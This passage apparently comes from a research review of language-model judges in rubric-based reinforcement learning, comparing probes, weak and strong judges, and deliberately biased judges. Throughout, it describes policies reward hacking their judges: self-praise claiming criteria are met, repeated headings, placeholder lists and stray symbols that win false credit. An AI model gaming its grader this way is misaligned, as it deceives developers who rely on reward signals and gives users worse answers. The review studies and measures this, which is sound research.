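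The comparison of layers raises another doubt. A probe on the first of the 1.7B model's 28 layers already scores 0.738, while the best layers reach about 0.84. Three quarters of the improvement over generated verdicts is therefore available after one layer, when the model has done very little processing. A probe at that depth may be using rough cues, such as an answer's style and vocabulary or the fact that some kinds of criterion are usually met. With only two sources of answers, it could also learn which source tends to fail. The later layers add about 0.10, which is perhaps a better measure of what the model gains by comparing the answer with the criterion.

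The team also used the same probe to grade an enlarged set that included answers from two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.741, still well above the 0.394 of the generated verdicts on that set. Half of the verdicts in the enlarged set concern the original answers, on which the probe agreed with GPT-4o 84.3% of the time. Since it agreed on 74.6% of the whole set, its agreement on the new answers must have been about 65%. This drop of nearly 20 points suggests that the probe had partly learned features specific to the answers it was trained on. That matters in training, because the policy's answers keep changing.

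Probe scores fell less when the subject changed. A probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical criteria. On science criteria, a probe trained on medical ones scored 0.702, compared with 0.754 for a probe trained on science criteria.

GPT-4o's own mistakes are harder to rule out. If GPT-4o regularly credits vague answers, the probe can learn to do the same, and the test will count this as correct. To check the labels, a person made 600 grading decisions on 100 PointRubric answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of them by weight. The disagreements were mostly about soft criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. The science labels, on which the main result depends, had no such audit. GPT-4o also did little better than chance on the disputed criteria in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, where a second opinion would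 be most useful.

### Teaching the judge to write its verdicts

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on GPT-4o's verdicts and then repeated the tests. The table shows the generated verdicts before and after.

| Judge | PointRubric, before | After | Science, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.560 | 0.413 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.443 | 0.708 |
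| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.496 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.642 |

Fine-tuning helped the 1.7B model most on both sets. On PointRubric, the model's written verdicts went from 0.518 to 0.902, above the 0.875 scored by a probe on the original model. A new probe on the fine-tuned model scored slightly lower than the original probe, at 0.845. If fine-tuning had made the model better at judging, the probe score should have improved too, so fine-tuning seems mainly to have taught the model to write down what it already encoded. On science, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts were still well behind its probe, at 0.708 against 0.828.

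The 8B model got worse on PointRubric, and the confidence intervals for its two scores don't overlap. Xie and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible reason is that fine-tuning taught the models to give "Yes" or "No" for a whole rubric at once, while the test required a 0 or 1 for a single criterion. This training would be more likely to hurt a model that already handled the test format well.

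Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, also found that fine-tuning largely taught the judge to format its verdict. Before fine-tuning, their 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge almost never wrote its verdict in the expected form. Afterwards it always did, but its accuracy fell from 0.700, measured from its output probabilities, to 0.659. A probe trained on the same human labels scored 0.753. They didn't tune the fine-tuning recipe, so the result doesn't show that probes are better in general.

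### Encoded, influential or used

A probe shows that someone with labels can extract a verdict from the model's hidden states, but not that the model used that information to produce its own verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that the information can be decoded, that changing the internal activity changes the verdict, and that the judge relied on the information. They have evidence for the first two and leave the third open. Xie and colleagues have evidence only for the first.

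Mukherjee and Sitaram ran their main test on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, in which the worse answer tends to look better. Averaged over 50 open judges, the verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. They then checked for shortcuts, which Xie and colleagues did not do in the same way. Answer length alone predicted the right choice about 80% of the time, and probe accuracy fell to 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. This suggests that the judges encoded some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect, but much less than the 84.6% figure implies.

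Probes had no advantage on two sets of answers in Indian languages, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric and people supplied the labels. This seems to contradict the science result, but each set had only 80 human scores, which is very little to train a probe on. Mukherjee and Sitaram also used a different measure, how well the scores correlated with human ones. Being equally lenient with every answer doesn't lower a judge's correlation, but it greatly lowers its macro-F1 when the cut-off is fixed. If the 1.7B model's main fault is a tendency to answer "Yes", both results could be right.

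*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the output format can distort a judgment. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The team traced which internal components affected the verdict in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Ratings and yes-or-no answers shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, and separate components then converted the result into the required format. Switching off the shared components ruined the models' judgments, but in four of the five models it harmed performance on knowledge tests no more than switching off random components did.

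These experiments support the idea that judging and stating the verdict are partly separate steps. But they tested grammar, sentence meaning, sentiment and preferences between answers, and none used a model as small as 1.7B parameters, so they don't show that the same thing happens when a small judge checks a rubric criterion.

### The probe as a training judge

For the training test, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt per pass. They fitted a new probe for this test on 500 graded answers for about $2.43. GPT-4o then scored each policy on 100 held-out prompts. The last two columns come from only eight groups of answers, sampled at the point in training where the team compared the policies.

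| Training judge | Policy score from GPT-4o | 95% interval | Judge's average reward | Spread within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 | – | – |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 | – | – |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 | – | – |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8B generated verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 | 0.706 | 0.102 |

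The 1.7B probe raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the 8B judge that wrote its verdicts raised it to 0.594. The 8B judge took 10.7 times as long to judge, about 25 hours compared with 2.3, partly because it has 4.7 times as many parameters. The whole training run took only 1.26 times as long with the 8B judge, because judging ran in parallel and the other steps took the same time.

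The saving is well established, but the claim that the probe trains a better policy is not. The intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap a good deal, and they account only for variation in the choice of test prompts. Each judge trained one policy from one random seed, so how much two runs with the same judge would differ is unknown.

The comparison also changes both the judge's size and the method of reading its verdict. When both judges were 8B, generated verdicts produced a better policy than the probe did (0.594 against 0.506), even though the probe had been far more accurate on the fixed science answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's rewards were saturated. It gave all four answers in every sampled group almost exactly 1.000, so it hardly distinguished between them. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify these tiny differences into full-sized advantages,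 so the policy may have been learning from noise. The team did not train a policy with generated verdicts from a 1.7B judge or with log-probability verdicts from a judge of any size. The log-probability judge would have been an especially useful comparison because it needs no labels and its cut-off doesn't matter when the reward is a continuous score.

Unlike a prompt, a probe needs access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also warns that a probe may need retraining whenever someone fine-tunes the judge.

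### Whether the policy exploited the probe

Xie and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking, for example by tracking the probe's reward and an independent score throughout training, but their figures give some reason for concern. The 1.7B probe gave the policy's answers an average reward of 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.643. The corresponding scores were 1.000 and 0.506 for the 8B probe, but only 0.706 and 0.594 for the generated verdicts. A policy that had learned to write whatever the probe wrongly rewards would produce a gap like those seen with the probes, but so could an overconfident probe. The two scores also come from different prompts and may use different formulas, since one sample answer has a GPT-4o score of −0.042, which the paper's stated formula can't produce.

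One policy trained against the 8B probe wrote an answer full of repeated formatting fragments, and GPT-4o scored it zero. The probe's reward for that answer isn't reported, but every reward in its sampled groups was close to the maximum.

GPT-4o also labelled the probe's training data, so its score is not an independent check. A blind comparison by a human is better evidence. On 100 held-out questions, the annotator preferred the 1.7B probe's policy 72 times and the untrained model 6 times, and was undecided on the rest. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be mostly illusory, but the untrained model is easy to beat, and no one ran a blind human comparison against the 8B judge's policy.

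GPQA-Diamond has known answers, so a policy can't score well there by exploiting a judge's errors. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about 10 more correct answers out of 198. Results varied by 2 to 4 points with the order of the answer options. The policy probably learned something useful, but a gain of this size doesn't rule out some reward hacking on the rubric questions.

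## Training against a weak judge and a strong judge

To test whether a policy exploits its judge, researchers need two scores throughout training, one from the training judge and one from judges that have no influence on the policy. If both rise, the policy is probably improving. If only the training judge's score rises, the policy is probably learning to write things that judge wrongly gives credit for. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked both scores, keeping the rubrics fixed and changing only the training judge.

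Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and training judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). All other settings were the same. The prompts and rubrics come from *RubricHub* (2026), a large dataset of model-written rubrics. In a sample of the medical prompts, each had 26 criteria on average, and about half the weight went to criteria that require a particular factual statement, so the rubrics are fairly specific.

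The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular checkpoints, each model graded every policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts, using the same grading prompt as the training judges.

### Choosing the two judges

Before training, the team had candidate judges grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject, and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority. The table shows the results for five of the candidates, in percent.

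| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, medical | False credit, science | Credit wrongly denied, medical | Credit wrongly denied, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
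| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The paper reports what it calls false-positive and false-negative rates, but these are shares of all verdicts, since in each subject they and the agreement figure add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited unmet criteria in 37.1% of its medical verdicts, so its error rate on unmet criteria alone must be higher.

The size of the difference depends on how many criteria the answers met. The panel gave the untrained policy about 29% of the available medical points, so these estimates assume the answers met 30% of the criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B would then have credited about 53% of the unmet criteria, GPT-4o-mini 15% and GPT-OSS-120B 7%. Meeting a criterion would raise an answer's chance of credit by 44 percentage points with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 63 with GPT-4o-mini and 82 with GPT-OSS-120B.

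The weak judge in the training runs was therefore much better than the worst candidate. *RubricHub* also reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B graded poorly, and its team chose GPT-OSS-120B instead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy against GPT-OSS-20B, which agreed with the panel almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B, so we can't tell from their runs whether a small but capable judge is good enough for training.

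### The exploitation rate

The team's main measure is the exploitation rate. Between one checkpoint and the next, the training judge starts to credit some new criteria, and the exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel members mark as unmet.

Suppose the judge credits 400 criteria at one checkpoint and 60 more at the next. All three panel members reject 27 of the 60, and two members reject another 6. The exploitation rate is 27/60, or 45%. The 6 disputed criteria don't count as exploited, and the original 400 don't enter the calculation, even if the judge was wrong about many of them.

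The rate can rise because the policy writes more answers that fool the judge or because it makes fewer real improvements. For example, if the next stretch of training again brings 27 false credits but only 10 genuine ones, the rate rises to 73% even though the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Most of the new reward is worthless in both cases, but the policy is getting better at exploiting the judge only in the first.

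Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts.

Ordinary grading errors explain some of this. If answers meet 30% of the criteria, the error shares in the table imply that about 31% of GPT-4o-mini's medical credits are false before any training, compared with 15% of GPT-OSS-120B's. For science, the figures are 44% and 17%. The comparison is rough because the table uses the panel's majority verdict, while the exploitation rate requires a unanimous one. The strong judge's exploitation rates start close to these levels and rise modestly. The weak judge's medical rate ends at about twice the level its ordinary errors would produce.

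### Scores on an outside benchmark

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the training judges, graded the responses using physicians' criteria as the rubric. The table gives the HealthBench scores and the panel's score for the policy trained against the weak judge, all in percent.

| Training step | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge | Panel's score, weak judge |
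|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 24.6 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 36.5 |
| 250 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 37.9 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 37.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 36.0 |

With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that the policy lost 25% of its gain up to the peak, but the paper's own figures give about 19%. With the strong judge, the score kept rising until step 350 and then barely changed. The weak judge's policy still finished 6.3 points above the untrained model, compared with 10.2 points for the strong judge's policy.

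The same thing happened with larger policies. The team trained 14B and 32B versions of the model on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The panel scored these policies higher than the 7B one, but the exploitation rates of all three policies started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A more capable policy learns more from a weak judge but doesn't seem to exploit it any less.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with newer policies. This study also comes from Scale AI and shares an author with the first, so it is not a fully independent replication. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs more than 20 times as much, graded the same answers. On the hard part of HealthBench, the score Claude gave an 8B policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's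 score rose to 72%. On a set of research questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

By then, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the medical criteria and Claude only 48.7%. Almost all the disagreement came from criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected; the reverse never made up more than 3.1% of the criteria graded. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science all of them reached the length limit. This is consistent with the policy having learned surface compliance. But the study had no run with a strong training judge, so it can't show that a better judge would have prevented the decline.

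A judge that is accurate before policy training can still become unreliable during it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies on mathematics and compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. One judge, a 1.5B model fine-tuned to check answers, did well on a fixed test. After about 450 training iterations, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts, and training eventually collapsed. The same model without the fine-tuning did not become unstable in this way.

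### A shorter test that favoured the weak judge

Another experiment with the same two judges suggests the opposite. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using five judges with identical rubrics. On the English part of HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 33.9%, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.2%.

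GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which probably raised the score of the policy trained with it. When the team regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, that policy's score fell to 30.8%, while the score of the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. The team did not regrade the GPT-OSS-120B policy. On GPQA-Diamond, which can be graded without a judge, both regraded policies scored 38.4%, averaged over ten orderings of the answer options.

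The judges in this experiment also differed in that they used implicit aggregation, gave no explanation and did little or no reasoning, which may have removed much of GPT-OSS-120B's advantage. That judge also seems to have rewarded longer answers. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of its policy's answers reached the limit, compared with 43% for GPT-4o-mini's policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues used separate verdicts, however, the weak judge's policy lengthened its answers more, to 4.1 times their original length on medical prompts, compared with 2.8 times for the strong judge's policy.

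The largest difference may be the length of training. Liu and colleagues trained each policy on 6,400 answers, while Mahmoud and colleagues used about a million in their medical runs. In the medical runs, the two policies had the same HealthBench score at step 50, after roughly 100,000 answers, and the policy trained against the weak judge began to decline only after step 200. A run of 6,400 answers may end before the choice of judge matters much.

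*QUBRIC* (2026) reports that a 32B training judge was competitive with a 235B judge and a commercial frontier model when the training data and settings were held fixed. Its explanation is that general capability matters less than whether the judge applies a given rubric reliably and distinguishes between answers. This is compatible with the Scale AI result, since GPT-4o-mini is weak in that respect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) goes further and argues that training is robust to mistaken rewards, but it relates the policy's quality to the judge's overall agreement with a stronger judge and does not examine how the effects of different errors vary.

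### Three kinds of false credit

To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected criteria that the training judge credited and all three panel members rejected. GPT-5.4 read each criterion along with the explanations from the training judge and the panel, and described the failure in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions into three main kinds of failure.

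The paper's examples of these sentences mention no subject matter, so a rubric from the same dataset helps make them clearer. Yang and colleagues reproduce its criteria, which are for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that happens when someone pulls a small child's arm. The answers below are invented.

The judge may accept an answer that meets only part of a compound criterion. For example, one criterion requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that describes the condition as much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7. The judge gives full credit to an answer that has the section but mentions only age 5. Accepting two items when a criterion asks for three is the same kind of error. The grading prompt forbids this, so the judge misapplied a correct instruction.

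The judge may also count implied content as stated. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to specify that cases of an injury peak between 2 and 3 years of age, the judge may credit an answer that only describes it as an injury of toddlers. If a criterion asks why older children rarely get the injury, the judge may credit an answer that only states that they rarely do.

Finally, the judge may credit an answer for covering the right topic when it doesn't make the required claim. For example, the rubric requires a wider range of ages at risk, from about 6 months to 5 or 6 years, but the answer mentions only that the risk varies with age and that parents of young children should be careful. This group of errors also includes accepting a related concept in place of the required one, such as a sprain instead of a partial dislocation.

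Liu and colleagues give two real cases of GPT-4o-mini's leniency, though with overall ratings instead of separate verdicts. In one, a physiology rubric requires the answer to identify the hormone motilin and mention the "migrating motor complex", a pattern of contractions in the gut. The answer identified motilin but did not mention the complex. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 out of 5, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 2.63.

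In the other, more serious case, an ethics rubric requires the answer to state clearly that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The answer addressed this question but concluded that overriding the refusal can be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. These cases don't seem exceptional, because GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the training answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed.

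### Seven times as many errors, in similar proportions

In the Scale AI runs, the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges.

The sevenfold difference is larger than the judges' accuracy before training would suggest. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit about 2.1 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B on medical criteria and 3.6 times as often on science criteria. Counting only unanimous rejections may change these ratios, but the simplest explanation is that training widened the difference by moving the policy towards answers that the weak judge misgrades, as expected when a judge's errors are systematic.

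The similar proportions suggest that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, but less often. If so, a developer can't expect a stronger judge to eliminate errors such as partial credit for compound criteria. Rewriting those criteria might help both judges.

But the sorting method could also have produced this similarity. The instructions to GPT-5.4 presuppose that the judge was fooled and forbid any mention of the content, which pushes the descriptions towards the same few phrases. Two of the paper's examples, one of inferred content and one of a substituted concept, describe the judge as accepting "broad plausibility" where the criterion required an exact characterisation. If the categories are that hard to tell apart, any two judges might show similar proportions. The two judges also used the same rubrics, so a rubric full of compound criteria would produce many partial-credit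 errors with either judge.

The sorting describes the errors but doesn't explain why a judge makes them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism and instead trains policies against judges with deliberately added biases.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

A developer who uses a cheap judge may not want to pay for a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge.

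At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt and an instruction to follow the criteria without mentioning them. The team then measures how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric. With ℓ for the log-probability per token, the gap is

Δ = ℓ(answer | prompt alone) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)

Suppose an answer has a value of −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, so the gap is −0.4. If training raises the second value to −0.8 and leaves the first unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write a rubric-following answer without seeing the rubric. If the policy is only learning tricks that raise the weak judge's scores, those answers may not become more likely, and the gap can stop shrinking or widen again.

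In each of the four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both improve early in training will correlate to some extent anyway, so a better test is whether they peak at the same time. According to the paper, both peaked at step 250 in the 7B medical run with the weak judge, although its table puts the panel's score 0.0003 higher at step 350, which is effectively a tie. Both peaked at step 200 in the 14B run, but in the 32B run the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. With the strong judge, both peaked near the end of training, so there was little reason to stop early.

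The signal would be useless if the gap closed because the policy's answers with the rubric got worse during training, so the panel graded those answers too. Their scores stayed between 75% and 83% on medical prompts and between 65% and 69% on science prompts. The untrained policy scored 75% on medical prompts when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score that the policy trained against the weak judge reached without it. The policy can evidently write much of what the rubric requires when it sees the criteria, partly because they contain many of the facts.

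The increase in answer length doesn't seem to explain the signal either. Answers grew more under the weak judge, but the gap stalled and reversed under that judge while it kept closing under the strong one.

Early stopping has a small benefit in practice. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap was at most 0.13 points below the ideal checkpoint by the panel's score, while the checkpoint with the highest training reward was between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it. On HealthBench, stopping the weak judge's run at its peak would have avoided a 1.5-point loss, but the strong judge's policy peaked 2.7 points above that peak. Early stopping avoids some of the damage from a weak judge, but it can't produce the improvement that a better judge would have. It also tracks progress only on the rubric's criteria, and even a strong judge can favour worse answers when the rubric leaves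 out something important.

### How reliable is the panel?

The exploitation rate is based on the verdicts of a panel of three language models, so errors in those verdicts affect it directly. To check for errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of the panel members and both training judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. The figures are macro-F1 scores in percent.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
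|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' labels confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker training judge. But they give no reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in both subjects. When the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation rate under the strong judge could be the panel's mistakes.

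Mahmoud and colleagues argue that their rates are a lower bound on what people would find because they require all three models to agree. This would be more convincing if the models made independent errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together are worth only about two independent votes, and in the table the unanimous verdict does no better than the best single member.

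Human labels are also noisy. In *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatic rubric writing, non-experts regraded 367 criteria from professional tasks and agreed with the experts' verdicts on only 64.0% of them, while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5%. A score of about 80% may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

A more specific gap is that the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on different prompts and rubrics. The panel's hardest task is grading answers from a policy that has learned to fool a judge over hundreds of training steps. If those answers also fool the panel, the true exploitation rate is higher than reported. The HealthBench results help a little because they use different criteria and a different grader, but that grader is also a language model.

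### One run for each judge

The size of the strong judge's advantage on HealthBench is uncertain, because each of the four main runs used a single random seed and the paper's confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. Yang and colleagues happened to repeat one of their medical settings with a 4B policy, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1% on the hard part of HealthBench. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.7-point gap between the best checkpoints of the weak and strong judges' policies in the Scale AI medical runs, and nearly as large as the 3.9-point gap at the end of those runs.

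The difference in exploitation is much harder to attribute to chance. By the end of training, the exploitation rate was more than 40 points higher with the weak judge than with the strong judge in both subjects, and the rise on medical prompts appeared at all three policy sizes. Panel errors could change the exact rates, but they would remove a gap that large only if they differed greatly between the two policies' answers.

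## Training against judges whose errors are known

A panel of language models can misjudge answers too, and GPT-4o-mini has many weaknesses at once, so we can't tell from the training runs above exactly which errors the policy exploited. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately building a known error into the judge. They can then measure when the policy starts to earn reward from that error and what harm this does.

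In one experiment, researchers added a known bias to a capable judge's scores. In another, they trained a policy against deliberately faulty checkers on a task where a program can compute the correct score.

### A bonus for one surface feature

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which two judges read every answer. The first applies the rubric as usual. The second looks for one surface feature and returns 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The reward is

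J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

where J_unbiased is the first judge's score (the clean score), b is the second judge's verdict, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. An answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.6 gets 1.1, which is more than a perfect answer without the feature.

Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which the team trained with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following. They tested four features:

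- certain words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" in the closing line on HealthBench
- blessing phrases, which in practice were polite or reassuring closing lines
- self-praise, such as a final sentence claiming that the answer meets the user's needs
- a fixed format, such as exactly three headed sections

Each feature had its own run on each dataset, for eight runs in total. Self-praise is the feature closest to surface compliance, because it includes claims to have done what the rubric requires.

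### When hacking starts and what it costs

The team used two signals to determine when hacking began. The first is the average difference between the reward and the clean score. This difference comes entirely from the bonus, so an average of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers earned it. The second is the share of high-reward answers in which a text-matching rule finds the feature. The team set the onset at the first step where both signals, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

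| Dataset | Bonus for | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
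| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |

Either signal can appear without a fall in the clean score, so the onset marks when the policy starts to collect the bonus widely, which may not be when its answers get worse.

The answers did get worse than those from training without a bonus, though. Training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with one for blessing phrases, and it fell to 36.1 with one for self-praise. Since the runs differ only in the bonus, the self-praise bonus probably caused the 11.3-point gap from the run without one.

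A language model grades HealthBench, but a program can check the constraints in IFBench, the instruction-following test for the VerInstruct policies. The IFBench score was 33.3 after training without a bonus, 27.3 with the bonus for words or format, and 23.7 with the bonus for self-praise. On both datasets, self-praise took the policy longest to learn and lowered scores the most.

This damage would not have shown up on Arena-Hard, where the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 and the one without a bonus scored 8.5. The team suspects that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same features.

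### Features that accompany good answers

To explain why the policy found some features so much sooner, the team calculated an odds ratio for each run from the answers in the first 60 steps. With B for "the answer has the feature" and T for "its clean score is above 0.5", the ratio is

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

Suppose 30% of good answers and 20% of weak ones have the feature. The odds are 30/70 and 20/80, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in weak answers.

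The team concludes that policies discover a feature sooner when it already accompanies good answers. Training makes good answers more likely, so features that tend to accompany them also become more common, and the policy receives the bonus more often. Self-praise fits this account because it has the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

The evidence is limited, however. It comes from six runs, and the run with the highest ratio had only the third-earliest onset. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the results mainly suggest that features of weak answers take longer to discover. They provide little evidence about features that strongly accompany good answers.

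The team also repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus made the onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for words on HealthBench. The paper reports that the link with the odds ratio held at every bonus size, but its figures contradict this. At both 0.3 and 1.0, format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet the policy found it more than 180 steps later.

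The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. The team suspects that the two runs showed no hacking because the policy hardly ever wrote blessing phrases in answers to VerInstruct prompts or used the fixed format in medical answers.

### How often the policy stumbles on an error

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the role of frequency using judges' natural errors. The judges compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with a reference answer. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as a stray symbol or a stock phrase that usually opens a chain of reasoning. A separate program, hidden from the policy, checks which answers are correct.

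For each such pattern, the team multiplied how often the policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them, and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time, receives about 3.1 false rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of them, and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time, receives only about 0.7. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

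Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, a 1.5B Qwen model, fell into any of the 14 patterns, so the team fine-tuned it to produce each one at a low rate. The policy then exploited its judge in 12 of 33 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six more runs, the team planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which would be exploited first. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

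All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy rarely solved. This follows from how GRPO compares answers within a group. A false answer that earns a reward has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight to earn one, but only about 0.5 if six of the eight do.

Exposure would also explain why two CHERRL runs showed no hacking. The second judge would have given the bonus whenever the feature appeared, but if the policy almost never wrote the feature, it had almost no bonuses to learn from.

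### How quickly an error spreads

After the onset, most features in CHERRL increased by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. The team calls how fast a feature spreads its exploitability, and how soon the policy finds it its discoverability. The exception was format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-reward answers, whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0.

The likely reason is that the policy had trouble producing the format. When the team asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced words 100% of the time, blessing phrases 98.7%, self-praise 95% and the format 66%. A weak policy may therefore fail to exploit an error that a stronger one could exploit easily, although only one slow run supports this.

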